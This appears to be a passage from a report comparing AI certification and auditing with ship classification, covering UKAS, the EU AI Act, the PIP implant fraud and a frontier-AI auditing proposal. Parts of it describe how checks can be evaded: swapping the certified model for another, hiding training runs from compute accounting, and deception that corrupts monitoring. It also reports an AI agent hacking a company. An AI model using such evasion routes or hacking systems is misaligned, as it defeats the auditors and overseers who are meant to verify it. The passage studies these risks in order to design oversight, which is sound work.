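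UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, accredits the certifiers themselves, and its staff watch the certifiers' auditors at work. While developing its AI scheme, it made such visits in the UK, the United States, China and India. In autumn 2025, seven certifiers were close to accreditation and twelve more were going through the process. BSI had by then certified companies including KPMG Australia. It later became the first body with both British and Dutch accreditation for this work, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*.

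This arrangement resembles the supervision of classification societies, with UKAS in the role of the European Commission and its inspectors. But those inspectors can board a ship and examine its steel directly, while UKAS's assessors watch an auditor review a company's procedures for checking its AI.

### One version in 26

DNV has issued certificates since 1864, and its conventional ones normally last three to five years. In its 2023 announcement, DNV said that for an AI-enabled system such a certificate "could be invalidated with each collected data point".

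Taken literally, this applies to systems that keep learning while in use. Many AI models do not, because their developers fix the parameters before release. A new data point does not change such a model, though it may show that the world has changed or that an assumption in the argument was wrong. The next update is a greater threat to the model's certificate. DNV also has a commercial interest in continuous assurance, since clients that need it keep paying for it.

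The problem is real all the same. Suppose that a developer updates a model every two weeks. Over a five-year certificate, that makes:

5 years × 52 weeks ÷ 2 = 130 versions

An annual survey examines one version in 26, or five of the 130. If a dangerous fault appears in one version and the developer happens to remove it in the next, an annual survey has less than a 4 per cent chance of examining the faulty version. If the fault lasts for six versions, or about three months, the chance is 6 in 26, or 23 per cent. These figures assume that the surveyor always spots a fault that is present, which is optimistic.

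A ship's parts are also replaced over time, but slowly, and physical evidence of its past remains. A surveyor who arrives in spring can still see corrosion from last winter. A deleted AI model leaves no such evidence unless its developer has kept a copy, along with its instructions and records of what it did.

One response is to test every version. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials, so 130 versions would need 390 million, which comes to about two and a half trials per second. This is easy for a computer if another program can recognise a failure, but impossible if a doctor has to read each answer.

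### What would have to trigger a new assessment

The alternative is to reassess a system when something important changes, as classification societies require when an owner alters a ship. For AI, the certificate would first have to specify the model version, its standing instructions, the tools it can use, and the sensors or documents it draws on. If the certificate listed only the model's name, a developer could give the model access to a bank account without anyone noticing that the system was no longer the one certified.

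Someone then has to sort the changes by how much checking they need. Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen may need only an automatic retest, while new training or a new tool may need a full assessment. The scheme's safety depends on this sorting. If 10 of the 130 versions contain a dangerous change and the developer's filter catches nine of them, one dangerous version is still released without a proper check. A developer under pressure to release on time also has a reason to describe a change as minor, so the certifier should write the criteria in advance and inspect a random sample of the changes that the developer classed as minor.

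Some important changes happen outside the software. In the ferry example, the situational awareness software relies on assumptions about the obstacles at its location. If a paddleboard club opens nearby, one of those assumptions may become false even though the code has not changed. A monitor that counts objects the software could not identify might detect this in a week. An annual survey could take a year, and a check triggered only by software updates might never happen.

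Monitoring also has to lead to action. For each assumption, the certificate could name a measurement, a limit, and what happens when the system crosses that limit. The ferry might slow down and call a human operator, while an office assistant might go back to its previous version. The measurements should go directly to the certifier, so that it does not have to rely on the developer's reports the way a classification society relies on the shipowner's.

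DNV's contracts would help with some of this. If a supplier improves the ferry's cameras and the new module still meets its contract, the assessor usually does not need to reassess the rest of the argument. The contracts help less with general-purpose models, because an update that makes a model better at programming can also change how it answers medical questions, and nobody can isolate one part of the model and guarantee that the change stays within it.

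### Who sells what

DNV's shipping competitors Bureau Veritas and RINA also certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. So does LRQA, one of UKAS's first seven candidates. Lloyd's Register sold LRQA, its certification business, in 2021 and now concentrates on shipping. DNV (2026) has also promoted AI management systems, and presented its work on them at an AI fair in Shenzhen in August 2026. Certifying a client's organisation is thus the societies' most widely available AI service, and the part of their business that least resembles classing a ship.

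BSI has gone further into testing. Its catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists services for verifying claims about a system's performance, bias and robustness, and for testing how well a client's adapted language model performs its task. It also lists assessments of biometric systems under the EU AI Act and audits for AIUC's certificate for AI agents. BSI launched several of these services only in October 2026, according to Singal's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (2026).

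The TÜV bodies, Germany and Austria's technical inspection companies, offer several marks of their own:

- **TÜV SÜD** has a mark for low-risk AI, which Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* reports was first meant for software that saves energy by controlling automatic doors, and for driverless vehicles that move goods inside warehouses and factories.
- **TÜV Saarland** awards a seal for tested AI applications. The published requirements in TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and begin by checking that the product is an AI system at all and that its use is legal.
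- **TÜV AUSTRIA** worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz and others on an audit catalogue for machine learning in safety-critical uses, which TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) describes as covering software development, reliable functioning, and ethics and data protection.

On 26 November 2026, the TÜV organisations presented their first joint certification programme, which will begin regular operation in 2027. It assesses AI systems in actual use, so it is closer to ship classification than a management-system certificate is. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* names three pilot partners: a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a service called CoPilot Pflege. The announcement calls the pilot a success, but three partners are too few to show how the programme would treat a client that should fail.

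The companies that sell AI certification also supply much of the evidence that customers want it. The TÜV association's study found that 73 per cent of respondents consider voluntary AI certificates and quality seals important. In BSI's survey, 63 per cent of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. Neither figure measures how much a customer would pay, or whether anyone would refuse to buy an AI product without a certificate. These certificates mostly lack the backing that insurers, ports and flag states give to ship classification.

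### Britain's doubts about certifying the certifiers

In September 2025, the British government decided that this market was too young for most kinds of certification. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies, which employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But the department could not tell how good their services were. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

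The roadmap did not consider certifying AI products, which it put outside its scope. It asked how to raise the quality of the firms that check them, and compared three options:

| Option | Who or what gets the certificate | The department's view |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual assessors | Most promising in the near term, but needs training and agreed skills first |
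| Process certification | A method, such as a test for bias | Market not yet mature enough |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Market not yet mature enough; too few standards |

The department's objections to process certification apply to AI systems too. Certifying a method may suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and a certificate is static while good practice is still changing. The department also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average. A developer that updates its model every two weeks would release between 13 and 26 versions while waiting for approval.

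The department found that assessors often cannot get the information they need. Some checks need only documents, while others need full access to the model's inner workings. Companies may withhold information because they fear losing trade secrets, or because they don't know what an assessor needs. An assessor whose certificate is optional has less power to insist on access than a classification society does.

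In 2026 the government set up a one-year consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assessors need and map what information they should see. Its members include BSI, UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The market's future is uncertain, and BCS's announcement, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, includes two very different forecasts. The government estimates that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, almost nineteen times its size in 2024, while the head of the consortium's industry group expects it to grow six-fold over the next decade.

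### Do advisers and certifiers stay apart?

A firm that helps a client design its AI controls and then certifies them is assessing its own work. The general standard for management-system certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, therefore bars a certifier from selling consultancy on management systems. A group that wants to offer both services must keep the certifier separate from the consultants.

BSI sells standards, training, consultancy, software and certification. It says it will not provide consultancy and certification to the same client "where there may be a conflict of interest". This restricts BSI, but the last clause lets it decide when the restriction applies. BSI is also Britain's national standards body, and it convened the British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006, the standard that governs certifiers like BSI. Classification societies also write the rules they apply, but IACS's minimum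 requirements and the IMO's goals limit what each society can do.

DNV's position is harder to judge. Hafver's presentation lists "classification and advisory" as one line of business and "advisory, certification, verification" among the services in another. DNV's *Artificial intelligence* offers developers advice on trustworthiness and compliance, but does not explain whether DNV could later certify the same system. DNV also wrote the recommended practice, so it could end up advising a client on how to meet it and then assessing the result.

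DNV also invests in the field through DNV Ventures, which *Shaping the future of AI assurance* describes as one of the first global investors in startups focused on trust in AI. If one of these startups sold monitoring software to a DNV client, DNV would profit from a product that its own assessors might have to criticise. OpenAI took part in the San Francisco launch of the 2026 position paper. Assessors need to talk to developers, and attending a launch does not compromise anyone, but an AI certifier would also hope to win a company like OpenAI as a client.

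Outsiders cannot tell whether either firm has favoured a client it advised, because only the firms can see whether they follow their published policies. To check, a buyer would need to know how often the certifier refuses or withdraws certificates and, for each certificate, whether any company in the group had advised the client in the previous few years and how much the client paid for each service. An accreditation body could collect and publish this information. RINA's failures on the *Erika* came to light because the ship sank and investigators read its survey records, whereas a poor AI certificate may never cause an accident serious enough to prompt an investigation.

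## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment of high-risk AI

The AI certificates sold by DNV, BSI and the TÜV bodies are voluntary, but the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some checks compulsory. A high-risk system must be assessed against the Act's requirements before its provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) puts it on the EU market. For most uses on the Act's own high-risk list, the provider does this assessment itself.

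### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes little or no obligation on most systems. Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in one of two ways.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires a third party to check, or a safety component of one. Software that controls the dose from a medical infusion pump is a likely example. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

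A provider can exempt its system from the Annex III list by judging for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must register the system and document its reasons, which the authorities may ask to see.

A notified body is a conformity-assessment organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products under an EU law. Whether a provider needs one depends on how its system came to be high-risk:

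| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies official standards or specifications, in which case it may assess the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
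| AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and marine equipment | Whoever the product's own law requires, once lawmakers have added AI requirements to it | Depends on the product; 2 August 2028 for machinery |

The last row means that the Act leaves AI in ships' equipment mostly to shipping law.

Tying AI rules to product rules avoids checking the same device twice, but it also carries gaps in the product rules over to the AI rules. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) point out that if a product does not need a third-party check, adding AI to it does not make it high-risk, even if the AI makes it more dangerous. They give the example of custom-made medical software whose advice could lead to a patient's death. Medical device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the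 high-risk rules do not cover its AI either. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has an interest in more third-party assessment, but the gap follows from the wording of the law.

### The new dates

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. Weeks before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months and moved the date for AI in products to August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that supervise assessment were behind schedule.

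Systems already on the market before these dates do not need an assessment until their design changes significantly. A provider may even keep selling new copies indefinitely, as long as the design stays the same. Existing ships are also exempt from most new design rules, but they are eventually scrapped. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### A face-recognition system on the third-party route

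Suppose a company sells football clubs a camera system that compares the face of everyone who enters a stadium with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. The conformity assessment procedure is in Annex VII of the Act. Whether a club may use the system is a separate question under data-protection law.

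The company applies to a notified body of its choice. If the customer were a police force, a public authority would take the notified body's place. The company must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several and keeping the most lenient answer.

The assessors begin with the quality management system, the procedures the company uses to design, test and monitor its products. They check, for instance, who approves a new version and what happens after a complaint. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check similar things, but here the assessors must also examine the product.

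The technical documentation must describe the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits, and explain how people will supervise it. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

If the company's tests do not satisfy the assessors, the assessors must either demand more or run their own. They can get full access to the training and test data where they need it. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods of verifying conformity have failed.

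The hardest judgment may be how accurate the system has to be. With invented figures, suppose 40,000 people enter the stadium, the list has 500 names, and the system wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons:

40,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 20 false alarms per match

The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not say whether 20 is too many.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The notified body's number appears beside the marking. If a high-risk system's marking has no number, the provider assessed the system itself.

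The notified body then audits the company's procedures periodically and may test the system again during those audits. The Act sets no interval for them, whereas a classed ship must be surveyed every year. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the problem by a deadline.

The client normally chooses and pays the assessor, as in shipping. The Omnibus changed who chooses the assessor for some systems built by the developers of general-purpose models and for AI in the largest online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the European Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. The notified body therefore has no reason to please the provider in order to be chosen again. The provider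 still pays the body directly, but according to the European Union the body acts on the Commission's behalf. Classification societies act for flag states in a similar way, except that the shipowner usually picks the society.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the football company adapted its cameras to detect spectators' emotions, the system would need a new assessment.

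Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The Act makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after release. For example, the provider could document that it will retrain its face-matching model every three months on new images, using a fixed test and a maximum error rate. The certificate remains valid as long as each update stays within the plan.

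This exception makes certification possible for software that changes every few weeks, but its value depends on how specific the plan is. "We will retrain the model to improve performance" could cover almost anything, while an auditor can check a plan that names the data, the test and the error limit.

On the third-party route, the company must also tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. But the company first decides which changes to report. Shipowners have the same discretion when they repair a ship without calling a surveyor.

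### Who writes the requirements

The law sets the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The details come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained to the European Ombudsman during an inquiry into how transparent and inclusive this process is. Once the reference is published, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

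The standards are late. The Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023. Both bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then only one standard had legal effect.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector". It covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not specify how many false alarms are acceptable for the football company.

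The delay affects biometric systems because their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission. If neither is ready by December 2027, every new biometric system listed in Annex III will need a notified body. Biometrics is the only area in Annex III where a notified body can be compulsory, so if biometric providers all follow the standards or specifications once they are ready, no system on the list will require outside assessment.

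A classification society writes the rules it certifies against, so it can revise them when its surveyors find a problem. A notified body may learn just as much about AI failures, but it has to persuade a standards committee to change the standard. The advantage of this arrangement is that a notified body cannot weaken the written requirements to attract clients. This advantage partly disappears where no standard exists yet, because each notified body has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means, and providers can look for the least demanding one.

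### How many notified bodies there are

Designation of notified bodies was still at an early stage in 2026. In March, the German inspection company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited to certify biometric AI under the Act. A member state must still designate an accredited body, and the Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the bodies that have been designated.

Some countries were not ready to designate notified bodies. Germany's law on applying the Act passed the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026). Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies for AI in medical devices.

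As a temporary solution, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, provided that an earlier review confirmed that they meet certain conditions, such as independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. New applicants will have to specify which kinds of AI they can assess, with separate codes for systems that process images, text or sound, and for generative AI.

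### What happened with breast implants

The EU has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, so that field provides the best evidence of how they perform. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

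PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never had the implants tested. It also never looked at PIP's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

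Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. A patient's right to claim damages would depend on national law.

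Schmitt lost in Germany that June, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP. In a different case in 2020, the same German court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body for neglecting its duties. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Court of Cassation overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company has always said that PIP deceived it too.

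PIP's documents described a safe implant, but the factory made a different one. An AI provider could do the same much more easily by submitting one version of a model for assessment and giving customers another. A notified body could detect this by using the system as an ordinary customer and comparing its outputs with those of the certified version.

### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

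In 2017, the EU replaced its medical device law with rules that began to apply in May 2021. Notified bodies must now audit a manufacturer at least once a year. They must also visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or check the manufacturing process. Each notified body had to apply for designation again under stricter conditions.

The AI Act's procedure is weaker than the one for medical devices. Annex VII does not require annual audits or unannounced visits, and it lets the notified body decide whether to test during audits. This is surprising in a law that the EU adopted 14 years after the discovery of the PIP fraud. Makers of AI-enabled medical devices must also follow the stricter device rules, but the company with the football cameras does not have to.

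The stricter medical rules also led to a backlog. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new law and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. The notified bodies estimated that they would have issued about 7,000 new ones by then, roughly a third of what the market might need. When the Commission published these figures in January 2023, only 36 notified bodies had been designated.

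Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The extension kept many products under the rules that PIP had exploited, though with closer supervision than before. In May 2026 the Commission set common procedures for assessments. These should give manufacturers more certainty when they deal with notified bodies, according to Roy in *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*.

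Jacobs and colleagues found that several assessment procedures for products other than medical devices did not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality system, so a notified body could approve a product's AI without checking how the provider managed it afterwards. The Omnibus, which amended the Act after they completed their analysis, partly fixed this weakness. The Act now requires an assessment of the quality system and continuing surveillance when a notified body assesses AI in these products.

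### General-purpose models: no notified body

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, separately from high-risk systems. These models need no assessment or certificate from a notified body, but a high-risk system built on one may still need its own assessment.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

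The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves. They can skip the external evaluation if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. They can also skip it if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release for further research.

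These commitments go further than the Act, which does not require outside evaluators. But the company that wants to release the model chooses the evaluators and initially judges whether an exception applies. There is no certificate for an evaluator to refuse. Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

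The code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because authorities do not presume that a company following it complies with the law. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The Commission is therefore the main outside check. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In this respect it has more power than a classification society, but it is unclear whether it has enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. By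 October, incidents at AI laboratories had become the first test of the new powers, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Should providers assess themselves?

The first argument for self-assessment is cost. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system between €3,000 and €7,500. At an assumed €1,000 a day, that pays for three to seven and a half days of an expert's time, which seems too little to test a complicated system properly. A thorough outside assessment would cost more and delay the product. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time.

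A shortage of assessors is a stronger argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 systems needed a third-party assessment, each took 30 working days, and Europe had 200 qualified assessors who each worked 200 days a year:

5,000 × 30 ÷ (200 × 200) = 3.75 years

The assessors would finish the first round just as the earliest four-year certificates came up for renewal. They would have had no time to carry out surveillance audits or assess modified systems and new products. Overloaded assessors might also rush, and a certificate from a rushed assessor could be worse than none if customers trusted it.

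Providers also know their own systems better than outside assessors do. A conscientious provider can test every version during development, while an outsider sees only a few. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment for most of Annex III on the ground that existing certifiers have experience with product safety, while these systems pose different risks. For example, an inspector who can test a lift may not know how to assess whether software treats job applicants fairly.

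The case against self-assessment is that it makes the conflict of interest worse. A shipowner who wants a lenient survey must find a classification society willing to risk its reputation, whereas a provider that assesses itself only has to persuade its own staff, who may miss a launch date or lose a bonus if they find a serious fault. PIP shows that outside assessment can fail too, but the company at least had to deceive its assessor.

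Faults are also harder to detect in many Annex III systems than in ships or implants. If recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants, each applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell that the software is to blame. Complaints are therefore unlikely to expose a careless self-assessment. Authorities can demand documents and test a system after its release, but they need to know which system to examine.

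Article 43 lets the Commission extend compulsory third-party assessment to the rest of the high-risk systems in Annex III, but the Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity test is sensible after the shortage of notified bodies for medical devices, but it could become circular. Companies have little reason to train assessors for a service that nobody has to buy, and the resulting shortage would then justify keeping third-party assessment optional.

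Random checks would need far fewer assessors. If authorities had 5 per cent of the 5,000 systems in the example assessed each year, the work would take 250 × 30 = 7,500 days, less than a fifth of the 200 assessors' capacity. Each provider would have about a 19 per cent chance of being checked at least once in four years. That is a much weaker safeguard than a compulsory certificate, but the risk of a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover would give providers a reason to assess themselves honestly.

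## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

The EU AI Act does not require a notified body to assess general-purpose models, so outside checks on the companies that build the most capable ones still depend largely on voluntary agreements. In January 2026, 48 researchers proposed a more regular system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Private auditors would examine a company's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that customers, investors and governments can use. Some of the researchers have a stake in the idea, including staff of the nonprofit METR and of Apollo Research, both of which evaluate frontier AI models.

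The proposal applies to companies whose models are at most a year behind the best available. It mostly excludes developers who publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover slower changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand tasks over to machines.

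### Why audit the whole company

A class certificate covers one ship. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of one AI model can be correct and still mislead people about the company, and describe four ways this can happen.

A developer usually has more than one system. It may run research versions, previews for partners and copies adapted for particular customers, and some internal tools have wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests only the main public chatbot may never see the riskiest system.

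The developer can also change a system without changing the model, by altering its instructions, filters or tools. Faults in these layers can last a long time. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

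An AI system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions. Strong controls can also keep the risk from a worrying model low.

The fourth mistake is to judge a company's security by its public product. The servers that store the weights may be much less secure, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

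Auditors would study the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Unexplained use of computers could point to an undisclosed training run. Interviews about who approves a release, and under what pressure, help auditors decide how far to trust the documents they receive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 20 systems and two have a serious fault. An auditor who examines one at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking a faulty system. For an auditor who examines four, the chance of picking at least one is:

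1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 37 per cent

If the company chooses which four, the chance could be zero.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much it can support.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, plus some internal documents | Testing found no sign of a particular danger in this system | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its documents and its practice |
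| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, decision records, staff interviews | The company tested as it described and followed its own release rules | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden a training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
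| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The company complies, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for statistical signs that the model they examined is the one customers use. The second check would make a fraud like PIP's harder.

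AAL-3 depends on "compute accounting", which means tracing what the company's chips did. The accounting has to be precise. In another invented example, a company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days over 90 days. If its records account for 97 per cent of them, the missing 270,000 chip-days are enough to run 3,000 chips for the whole period. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

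In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

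An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. These estimates are very rough, but even the top figure is small for a company that builds frontier models. Secrecy and a shortage of qualified people look like bigger obstacles than the fee.

Companies could fix problems before the auditors published their report. This is good for safety, but it means the auditors may have found problems even if the report is favourable.

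### Findings that expire

An accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to every finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If a condition no longer held, the finding would automatically lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditors reviewed the change.

Auditors would check each part of the company as often as that part tends to change. They might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. They would also conduct a separate review for each training run, release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings and alert the auditors to any departure from what they had approved.

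A ship's class lapses automatically when a survey is overdue, on a date that anyone can work out in advance. An AI audit finding would also lapse automatically, but only after a change to the system, which someone has to notice and judge significant. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to warn auditors of coming changes, but concede that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, findings will lapse so often that customers stop paying attention, and if it is too high, the auditors' conclusions will describe a system that no longer exists.

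### Lessons from six fields, and from ships

The proposal draws on food safety, consumer product testing, safety engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. Food producers test at several stages because a single test misses too much. China's 2008 milk scandal showed that one failure can destroy trust in a whole industry. Companies voluntarily pay product-testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories for certification if buyers avoid products without it.

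Safety engineers look for hazards in how a system's parts interact, and treat near misses as warnings. Aviation also requires that designs be approved and incidents reported. But Brundage and colleagues also blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on a system that let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

Penetration testers are hackers whom a company hires to attack its computers. They search creatively for weaknesses instead of working through a checklist, then help the company fix what they find. The proposal also borrows from financial auditing, taking the distinction between error and fraud and the idea that outsiders can inspect highly confidential records under professional rules. It treats Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

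Shipping is not among the six, though the record of the classification societies would have been useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend several layers of assessment. The *Erika* also went through several layers of inspection, but most of its inspectors relied on one society's assessment of the hull. Similarly, if an insurer, a hospital and a government agency all rely on the same AI audit, they share a single check. Another layer adds protection only if its inspectors gather some evidence of their own.

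The proposal would use standard contracts to stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Shipping also has tested rules on class-hopping, where a shipowner switches classification societies. The owner must deal with overdue repairs before the new society issues certificates, and in the EU the old society must hand over the ship's history. Similarly, an AI company that replaced its auditor could have to resolve open findings first and let the old auditor pass on its working papers.

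Finally, auditing a whole company achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. Malta, for example, ignored RINA's advice about the company that ran the *Erika*.

### When the audited company pays

Brundage and colleagues treat how auditors are paid as an unsolved problem. They would ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but accept that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Even a nonprofit auditor that doesn't need the company's money needs its permission to do another audit.

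They propose further safeguards in the meantime. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company and should sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. People who move between auditors and AI companies should wait before working on the same audits, and auditors should publish their financial ties. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

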